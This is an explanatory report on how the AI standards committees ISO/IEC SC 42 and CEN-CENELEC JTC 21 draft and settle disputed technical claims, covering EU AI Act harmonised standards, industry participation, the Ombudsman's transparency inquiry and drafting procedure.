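# How consensus standards committees settle disputed technical claims about AI risk

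## The two committees and the legal force of their standards

Two committees write most of the formal technical standards for artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run the European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (JTC 21). A standard is a numbered document that a company can follow and an auditor can check the company against. It might specify how to run a risk management process, or how to measure whether an image classifier still works on blurred pictures.

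Some of the science in these documents is unsettled. Researchers disagree, for instance, on how much testing it takes to show that an AI system is robust, meaning that it keeps its level of performance when conditions change or somebody disturbs its inputs. Committee members disagree about it too, but they still have to agree on a text. In the European Union, that text can change who has to prove what when a regulator questions a product, so how a committee settles a disputed claim has consequences outside the committee.

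### SC 42 and JTC 21

SC 42 is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee through which ISO and IEC handle information technology. JTC 1 resolved to create it at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and ISO gives 2017 as the creation date. Its members first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC completed the ratification that May, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). In Beijing, the members also voted to extend the programme of work beyond engineering to societal concerns. Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired SC 42 since its creation, and his term now runs to the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) handles the administration as secretariat.

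Each country is represented by one national body, such as DIN for Germany, which casts the country's single vote. A national body can join as a P-member, which commits to participating actively and voting, or as an O-member, which may only observe and comment. SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in 2025.

CEN and CENELEC have national members in 34 European countries. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, runs its secretariat (CEN-CENELEC, *Standards support a competitive Europe*, 2025). Sebastian Hallensleben was its chair in July 2026, when he spoke at a conference in Shanghai (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

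SC 42 leads the AI work of ISO and IEC and advises their other committees. In CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022), the founding members of JTC 21 committed to standards that "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". Somebody who objects to a draft in JTC 21 can therefore appeal to the wording of a particular statute, which is not possible in SC 42.

### Who does what inside a committee

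Working groups, each led by a convenor, do the drafting. SC 42 has groups for foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods. It also shares a larger number of joint groups with other committees, on subjects such as AI testing and functional safety. The convenors come from many countries. When ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed them, Ireland's national body had supplied the convenor for trustworthiness, and China's had supplied the convenor for computational methods.

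Experts in a working group act in a personal capacity, under the rules in CENELEC's *Technical Committee (or Subcommittee) Working Group*, and commit to giving the group their best advice. They do not cast their countries' votes. A national group called a mirror committee decides how each country's national body will comment and vote. In Luxembourg, a single national commission gives its members access to the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, the country's standards body. The same small group of people can therefore argue a point in both committees.

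A disputed claim can therefore enter a draft through the working group or through a formal comment from a national body. An expert who argues in the working group for a stricter test and loses can still persuade colleagues on the mirror committee at home to raise the argument in the national body's comments.

CEN and CENELEC each have a Technical Board (BT), which oversees the work programme and can change a committee's procedure. CEN-CENELEC's training slides for new committee officers (2026) present the board, the technical committee and the working group as three levels of decision-making. ISO and IEC also have management boards, and both boards had to approve SC 42 before it could start.

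Outside organisations can take part as liaisons, but they have no vote. In SC 42, Category A liaisons can contribute to the work of the whole committee. They include the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Category C liaisons take part only in working groups. The three that ISO lists are the European Parliament, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the TIC Council, a trade association for testing and inspection firms. SC 42 is also linked to dozens of other technical committees, on subjects from nuclear instrumentation to dentistry. In JTC 21, Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.

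### From proposal to publication

Both committees publish three main kinds of document. A full standard, called an International Standard in SC 42 and a European Standard (EN) in JTC 21, can contain requirements and needs the most agreement. A technical specification can also contain requirements but needs less agreement. A technical report contains only information. When members cannot settle a question, they can publish a specification or report instead of a full standard. The type of document can also vary within a subject. In SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks, the first part is a technical report and the second is a full standard on formal methods.

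A full standard normally goes through these stages:

1. Proposal: the members vote on whether to start a project. For standards under the AI Act, a request from the Commission comes first.
2. Drafting: the working group writes the text. In SC 42 the national bodies also comment on a committee draft.
3. Enquiry: SC 42 sends a Draft International Standard (DIS) to all national bodies for comment and vote. JTC 21 holds a Public Enquiry, in which the public can comment through the national bodies, which also vote.
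4. Comment resolution: the working group goes through the comments and revises the draft.
5. Final vote: the national bodies vote on a Final Draft International Standard or, in Europe, hold the Formal Vote.
6. Publication: in Europe the national bodies must then adopt the standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

In the 2022 business plan, CEN-CENELEC estimated that a European Standard takes roughly three to five years to develop. It also noted that the draft AI Act implied having standards ready by the end of 2024, but even three years from the date of the plan ran into 2025.

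Members aim for consensus throughout. Guide 2, the common ISO and IEC vocabulary for standardisation, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that seeks to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Opposition is "sustained" if the objector maintains it after the committee has tried to resolve it. A committee must therefore hear serious objectors and try to satisfy them, but it doesn't need unanimity or proof that the agreed text is correct. Applying the definition takes considerable judgement about which issues are substantial and which interests are important. The votes have separate thresholds.

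### What a harmonised standard does in law

Most standards are voluntary and have no special legal effect. Harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request to support a particular EU law, are different. CEN-CENELEC estimates that they make up about a quarter of European standards.

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set out broad "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act does the same. For example, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but standards bodies largely decide what level is appropriate and which tests would show it.

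The Commission made its first standardisation request for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and issued an amended version in 2025. These are the requests numbered M/593 and M/613 in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In the reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission gave the scope as the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43:

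| Article of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| 10 | Data and data governance |
| 11 | Technical documentation |
| 12 | Record keeping through logs |
| 13 | Transparency towards those who deploy the system |
| 14 | Human oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 17 | The provider's quality management system |
| 43 | Conformity assessment |

The European Commission's public FAQ has a list of ten requested subjects that does not exactly match this one. It includes risk management, which Article 9 of the Act covers, and has no separate entry for technical documentation. Both lists include robustness. Neither covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission had issued no request for these models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

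After CEN and CENELEC publish a harmonised standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means its system is treated as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. A public authority can still challenge the system, but it then bears the burden of proof. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must itself show that the method satisfies the law.

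If a cited standard sets fixed robustness tests, a provider whose system passes them does not have to argue that they were the right ones. An authority that thinks the tests are too weak has to show that the system still falls short of the Act. For most practical purposes, the committee has settled which tests are adequate, even if researchers still disagree.

So far only one AI Act standard provides the presumption. EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month.

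### Two judgments on whether standards are law

Private bodies write harmonised standards that have public effects, a tension the Court of Justice of the EU has addressed twice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier after floors cracked in a Dublin youth centre built on the supplier's crushed stone. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such material. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. In part, the Court cited the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone met the terms of a private contract.

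*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused because standards bodies sell these documents and claim copyright in them. The Court of Justice overturned the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

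How far the two rulings apply to the drafting of standards is still disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, relied on both in a complaint to the Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that the rule of law requires openness in how a standard is made as well as in the result, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the working documents to be made public. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final drafts. It pointed out that since *James Elliott* it has moved the citations of harmonised standards from the Official Journal's series for communications to the one for legislation. But it also called standardisation "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". It maintained that it may not interfere with technical content if the procedure is sound and the text complies with the law, which would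 leave disputed technical claims to the committee.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How an SC 42 standard becomes a European one

Only European standards have the legal effect, but their text can come from SC 42. The Vienna Agreement lets CEN and ISO share work instead of duplicating it. The JTC 21 business plan describes three routes to a European standard. JTC 21 can put a published ISO/IEC standard through the European enquiry and Formal Vote. It can leave the international side to develop a text under the Vienna Agreement. Or it can write its own standard, which CEN-CENELEC call "homegrown" and reserve for specifically European needs.

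The Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but those on AI have not always fitted. It found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's 2023 standard for AI management systems, did not match the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. SC 42 and JTC 21 do work together in other areas. SC 42 has had a group for this cooperation since 2022, and its 2025 plan included a joint ballot on a series of technical specifications about AI and functional safety.

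A standard adopted in Europe creates a presumption of conformity only if it also satisfies the Commission's request and appears in the Official Journal. An SC 42 compromise that meets these conditions would have legal effect in the EU even though national bodies from outside Europe helped negotiate it.

### The AI Act's timetable

CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards. The Parliament's briefing gives the next deadline as August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The first standard came out only in October 2026, so they missed that deadline too, whichever date is correct.

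The delay changed the law. In July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Late standards were among the reasons they gave in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", along with delays in setting up national authorities. The main dates are now as follows, in line with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

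| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
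| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas of Annex III, such as biometrics and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If no JTC 21 robustness standard has been cited by 2 December 2027, Article 15 will still apply to Annex III systems, and their providers will have to demonstrate robustness without a cited standard.

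## Who takes part and who is missing

A person has to join JTC 21 to change a clause in one of its drafts. Most experts join through the national body of a European country, which is the only route that leads to a vote. Others join through four organisations that EU law entitles to take part, or through non-profit bodies that attend in their own right.

### Joining through a national body

To take part, an expert joins their country's standards body, pays a membership fee and asks for a place in the national delegation. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, called this "a business-oriented model" in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). *Bias baked in* draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards, as well as social media and public documents.

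The fee is no real obstacle for a multinational, but smaller participants also have to find time and travel money, because experts typically pay their own fares and hotels. Between February 2024 and November 2025, JTC 21 held plenary meetings in Dublin, Bath, Turin and Copenhagen, among other cities. The committee planned its May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, Norway, as a hybrid event, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Experts could save the fare by joining online but still needed four free days. Newcomers also have to learn the system. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

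Public money covers some of these costs. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites both StandICT.eu, a scheme that funds experts in need, and grants for recruiting experts from civil society, universities and small firms.

A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, which can make its view look like agreement between countries. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees also suggested that large companies pay consultants to sit on national committees where they have no office. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Dornier had seen an expert from one country defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. These accounts are anecdotes,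 and nobody has published a count of how often this happens.

During the Public Enquiry, anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment on a draft without joining the national body (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, December 2025). By this stage, though, the working group has already chosen the draft's structure and most of its wording, and some countries close their consultations before the overall deadline.

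### The Annex III organisations

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, requires the European standards bodies to involve small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Its third annex sets the criteria for organisations that represent them with EU funding, so people in the field call these "Annex III organisations". (The AI Act's Annex III is unrelated.) All four follow JTC 21. The European Commission described their roles and average annual funding in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman:

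| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on operational aspects |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These sums cover all of the organisations' work on standards, and AI is a small part of that work. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standardisation and about 14 to 17 experts in technical committees on subjects including hairdressers' gloves and wind turbines. It gave these figures at a January 2026 training event, in its part of CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). Before ETUC joins a committee, it asks whether it has the resources to stay for several years.

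An Annex III organisation can join any technical committee as an observer and any working group as an expert. It sees the working documents and can comment during the Public Enquiry and the Formal Vote. Unlike other experts, it can also submit a formal opinion, favourable or unfavourable, on a draft. National bodies see the opinion while the ballot is open and again alongside the results, but it has no effect on the outcome. ETUC said it rarely uses this right, which it called "nice to have" with "limited teeth".

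To change the result of a vote, ETUC would have to persuade the national bodies, and it doesn't have an expert to send to each of the 34 countries. Its slides call the whole system "pay to play". A company that helps write a standard gets a return on the expense when it sells compliant products, but a trade union doesn't. The European Commission, citing its own 2025 evaluation of the Regulation, said EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs. It also acknowledged that the length of the process, the way standards bodies are run and a lack of skills still make it hard for these organisations to contribute.

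Other non-profits also take part. ETUC reports that Equinet (a network of European equality bodies), the 5Rights Foundation (which works on children's rights online) and ForHumanity attended the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025. SaferAI, which works on the risks of advanced AI, attended through its national delegation, where it could help shape a vote.

### Two counts of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. To get around this, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It included people who claimed to be involved and people whom others clearly described as involved, and added a few more from sources such as speaker profiles. By January 2025 it had found 143 people:

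| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% counts corporations and consultancies together. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the committee. Nearly a quarter worked for US corporations, several of which had more than one representative. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each.

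The sample depends on who advertises committee work online. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume this creates a bias, but one seems likely, because consultants can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while civil servants gain little from it. It is also unclear how much of the committee the sample covers. The Commission counted more than 200 registered experts in January 2025, which would make the sample of 143 a large share. *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 academic study by Hennessy and Mügge, puts the membership at more than 1,000, which would make it about a seventh. The higher figure may include people who joined later or who rarely attend, since only about 200 people registered for the Copenhagen plenary.

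In its January 2025 response, the European Commission acknowledged that "the industry still represents the majority of participants". But 13 months later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness Task Group had launched on 14 March 2025.

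The Commission did not say how many people answered the survey, what the response rate was or how large each group was. The results are on an online platform that requires a login. ETUC listed the survey's topics, including the interests that participants represent and the time they commit, but gave no figures.

Both counts could be accurate, mostly because they may have classified consultants differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with industry, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well tick "independent". If all 24 consultants in the 2025 sample had done so, corporations would make up only 38% of it, and academics, civil society and consultants together would make up 42%. If 12 of the 29 remaining people were also officials or independents, the same 143 people would produce the Commission's majority.

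The response rate could matter too. ETUC leads the task group that ran the survey, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer it. Membership may also have changed in the months between most of the LinkedIn research and the questionnaire.

Corporate Europe Observatory published its method and categories, so its count is the easier one to check. It is good evidence that company employees were the largest single group in early 2025. Whether industry had a majority depends on whom the consultants were working for, which neither count shows.

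### Who votes and who writes

National bodies cast the votes, so the make-up of their mirror committees may matter more than that of JTC 21 itself. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory found corporate shares of 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. The UK takes part because its national body remained a member after Brexit. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. The Dutch committee had more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

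Many members of these committees do very little. An officer on one of them told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Employers with money to spare can pay someone to be one of the five. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as draft text. On robustness, a company that submits its own testing procedure gets a head start, because everyone else then has to argue for changes to it.

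Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including the Irish one. Under the rules, heads of delegation must present the position their mirror committee agreed on, but they have some room in how they present it. One JTC 21 expert said a delegate can "abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object".

Companies have also hosted or sponsored meetings. The February 2024 plenary took place at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. When asked about a conflict of interest over the Dublin venue, the European Commission replied that the host country's national body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath.

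Other groups hold some important roles, however. SBS convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they are very active in the working groups and make a difference there. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers by February 2026. Hennessy and Mügge, who interviewed ten people off the record, found that the EU had intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights.

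JTC 21 is also short of technical experts, despite the many companies on it. ETUC reported in a newsletter that Commission officials at the Copenhagen plenary blamed the long delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The same newsletter included a request for more contributions to the standard on datasets. Many of the company representatives may be standards or policy specialists who can negotiate a text but don't test AI systems for a living. If so, adding industry seats would not necessarily bring in people who know how to measure robustness.

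Expertise on fundamental rights is also scarce. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret these rights. The Commission says that JTC 21 has many more experts in law and fundamental rights than committees working on other product safety laws. Both could be right. Previous harmonised standards dealt mainly with health and safety, so JTC 21 could have more of these experts than other committees and still have too few.

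### SC 42

SC 42, which had 51 P-members by November 2025, includes the national bodies of the United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and several European countries, according to Hennessy and Mügge.

SC 42 has no published breakdown of its individual experts like the ones for JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory relied on a 2004 study of ISO standards in general. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. The figures predate SC 42 by over a decade. People active in both AI committees said that JTC 21 was more diverse and that Big Tech made up nearly all of the participants at the international level, but this is only their impression.

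More is known about the leadership. As of January 2025, the chair was a vice president in Huawei's research arm. The working group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. The chair comes from the United States but worked for a Chinese company, so a person's country may be a poor guide to whose interests they have in mind.

Research on regional influence is mixed. Hennessy and Mügge note that scholars have paid special attention to China's growing presence in ISO and IEC, while other studies have found that Europeans and North Americans have more influence on standards for information and communication technology. Those findings concern much broader fields than AI, so they are weak evidence about SC 42.

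The absence of some groups from SC 42 matters in Europe because JTC 21 reuses SC 42's work. Hennessy and Mügge counted roughly 20 of SC 42's 82 published or planned AI standards that overlap with JTC 21's programme. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of the seven were corporate representatives. The Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join ISO committees, and taking part in both SC 42 and JTC 21 would double the resources they need, as Dornier pointed out.

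The definition of risk shows how participation can affect what gets challenged. ISO treats risk as risk to an organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have allowed companies to weigh people's rights against profit. By this account, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21, where different people considered it in light of the Act.

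### Secrecy about members and meetings

In a JTC 21 meeting, participants hear a speaker's name and country. Consultants do not have to say publicly who is paying them. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can tell outsiders. Experts who pass on information that is not in the official minutes may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. The two organisations' internal regulations also restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work, and only members receive the minutes. One source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that it was impossible even to discuss who was on the committee.

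CEN and CENELEC say they have been more open about AI than usual. JTC 21 has a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman. In autumn 2024 the committee's chair published a dashboard of several dozen projects, which he called "highly unusual" for a standards committee. Outsiders can therefore see which standards are in progress, but they can't find out who argued for a particular test or who that person works for.

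### The Ombudsman case

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the committee's working group on operational aspects. On 16 July, the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. The Commission replied in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas or minutes directly.

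The complaint, case 1974/2025/MIK, sought access to affiliations and documents, as well as rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, consultants would disclose their clients and the Commission would do more to balance the interests represented.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members' names and affiliations. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. The Commission had told the group in January that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how standards bodies produce them. Anjinho found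 this hard to reconcile with recent case law.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It argued that the Court's ruling on access in *Public.Resource.Org* did not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because these are not part of EU law. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

The European Commission defended industry's dominance of JTC 21 by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes strong technical expertise and knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It said the rules for expert groups would not suit the committee because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

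This is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule. People who build and test AI systems know things about robustness that few outsiders do, and a committee without them would probably write worse tests. It is a much weaker argument against disclosure, since nobody would lose their seat by naming their employer or clients. The Commission said only that publishing the make-up of groups and their documents would require assessing the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. That concern is reasonable for drafts of documents that national bodies will later sell, but not for a list of employers, which is not a product. In January 2025, the Commission had also cited the protection of personal data. This could justify withholding names, but the committee could still publish totals for each type of employer.

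In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the process and tries to make it inclusive, but that transparency remained an issue. The Court had not decided whether there was also an overriding public interest in releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss, among other things, whether the Commission had the legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

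Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the official summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless stressed that transparency is important when drawing up measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and she made suggestions.

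The Ombudsman investigates only EU institutions, so the decision clears the Commission but doesn't cover CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and someone who reads a draft robustness requirement still can't look up who wrote it.

The law behind these arrangements may soon change. In October 2026, Adach (2026) welcomed a Commission proposal to replace the Regulation, writing on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, has called for clearer governance of technical committees and for funding to help small firms, trade unions and civil society take part. The Annex III organisations owe their place in JTC 21 to the current Regulation, so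 their rights and funding will depend on the terms of the new one.

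## Scoping, drafting and answering objections

By the time countries vote on a draft, its working group has usually dealt with most of the objections to it. The group behind JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management worked through more than 400 challenges to how it had answered objections before the public could read the text. Anyone who wants to influence a requirement should therefore start early, ideally before the group drafts it.

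SC 42 follows Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives for this work. JTC 1 used to have its own supplement, but a single edition for every ISO and IEC committee took effect on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). JTC 21 follows the Internal Regulations of CEN and CENELEC.

Suppose SC 42 wants a standard for AI systems that recommend which job applicants to interview, and some members think providers should have a person review every recommendation. Ana, an expert from one of the national bodies, doubts that this is enough. People often follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias), so she wants providers to measure how often reviewers catch a bad recommendation. Other experts reply that the result would depend too heavily on how a provider sets up the test to mean much.

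### The proposal and its scope

Ana can't propose a project herself. Under ISO/IEC (2026), a proposal can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, a Category A liaison, or the management boards and chief executives of ISO and IEC. Consumers International, a Category A liaison, could propose a standard in SC 42, but the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a Category C liaison, could not.

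The proposer has to justify the project, nominate its leader and make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline. This gives the proposer a lot of influence over what the other participants debate.

The P-members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. A new standard needs the approval of two-thirds of those voting, and at least five of the members in favour (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members) must also name experts to work on it. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against the project without a written justification, though the secretariat isn't allowed to judge the quality of a justification. In a committee with 51 P-members, ten votes for and five against would be enough to start a project if everyone else abstained.

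Ana's best chance to influence the standard may be to get the word "effective" into the proposal. If the proposed scope is "requirements for arranging human review", her opponents can answer that measuring the reviewers' performance is out of scope. If it is "requirements for effective human review", they have to argue about whether the measurement is a good idea. Widening the scope later is harder because it takes another two-thirds vote.

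If a subject isn't ready for a standard, the committee can study it first as a preliminary work item, which lapses if there is no formal proposal within 24 months. An approved project has 36 months to reach the final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year for a full standard. If it misses the deadline, ISO and IEC cancel it automatically. This puts members who want a standard under pressure to compromise and gives those who would prefer none a reason to keep arguing.

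Members of JTC 21 also vote on new work and can approve a proposal "with comments", which the working group then has to resolve. According to ETUC, they approved new wording for the scope of both parts of the AI trustworthiness framework in autumn 2025. On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board stopped registering proposals with no direct link to the Commission's standardisation request. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through Public Enquiry and the responsible working group has resolved the comments. Until then, anyone with a new concern about AI risk has to fit it into an existing draft or wait.

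### Full standard, specification or report

Under the Directives, SC 42 can publish a technical specification instead of a standard if the subject is still developing or if the committee can't resolve the technical issues in time. It can also turn a draft standard into a specification after the draft fails a vote.

A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. Competing specifications can offer different technical solutions, as long as they don't conflict with an existing International Standard. SC 42 could therefore publish one specification that includes Ana's measurement and another that doesn't, then wait to see which works better. Converting either into a full standard would take another two-thirds vote.

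A technical report needs only a simple majority, but ISO/IEC do not allow it to contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. It could summarise the research on automation bias, for example, but could not recommend that anyone act on it.

Ana's supporters could also use a Publicly Available Specification, which is meant for urgent market needs. It can contain binding requirements and needs only a simple majority to pass. It expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

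These fallbacks are much less attractive for JTC 21's work on the AI Act. Only a full European Standard can become a harmonised standard, so publishing a specification instead would forfeit the presumption of conformity. Members who want that presumption have a strong incentive to keep the full standard and weaken the disputed sentence.

### "Shall", "should" and informative annexes

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet the requirements but can ignore the recommendations. The AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may" adapt after deployment. When JTC 21 copied the definition into its risk management draft, it changed the word to "can", because "may" would have read as permission.

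Drafters can also move a passage out of the main text. The main clauses and any "normative" annexes contain what a user has to follow, while an "informative" annex contains examples and explanation. Ana's idea could appear in several forms:

| Wording | What a provider has to do |
|---|---|
| "The provider shall measure how often reviewers detect incorrect recommendations." | Carry out the measurement |
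| "The provider shall document its reasons for relying on human review." | Write down reasons, with or without a measurement |
| "The provider should measure how often reviewers detect incorrect recommendations." | Nothing, although the standard recommends the measurement |
| An informative annex describes ways to measure detection. | Nothing |

Both sides might accept "should measure", because Ana would get the measurement into the standard and her opponents would know that no provider could fail an audit for skipping it. The experts could agree on this wording without establishing whether reviewers catch errors.

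Definitions can also affect who wins an argument. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went to Public Enquiry, defines "state of the art" as technical capability based on consolidated findings. According to a note, this means generally accepted good practice, and not necessarily the latest research if it is still experimental. The definition is sensible for a document that companies may use for years, since a single new paper could turn out to be wrong, but it also makes it difficult to use recent research to strengthen a requirement. An expert who presents a new finding about how AI systems fail may be told, correctly, that it isn't the state of the art yet.

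### Comments and the answers to them

In SC 42, the working group continues drafting until it reaches consensus on a text. The committee then normally circulates the text as a committee draft and gives national bodies eight to 16 weeks to comment. Under the Directives, this is the main stage for taking their comments into account. The chair can skip this stage, but shouldn't if that would compromise consensus or quality.

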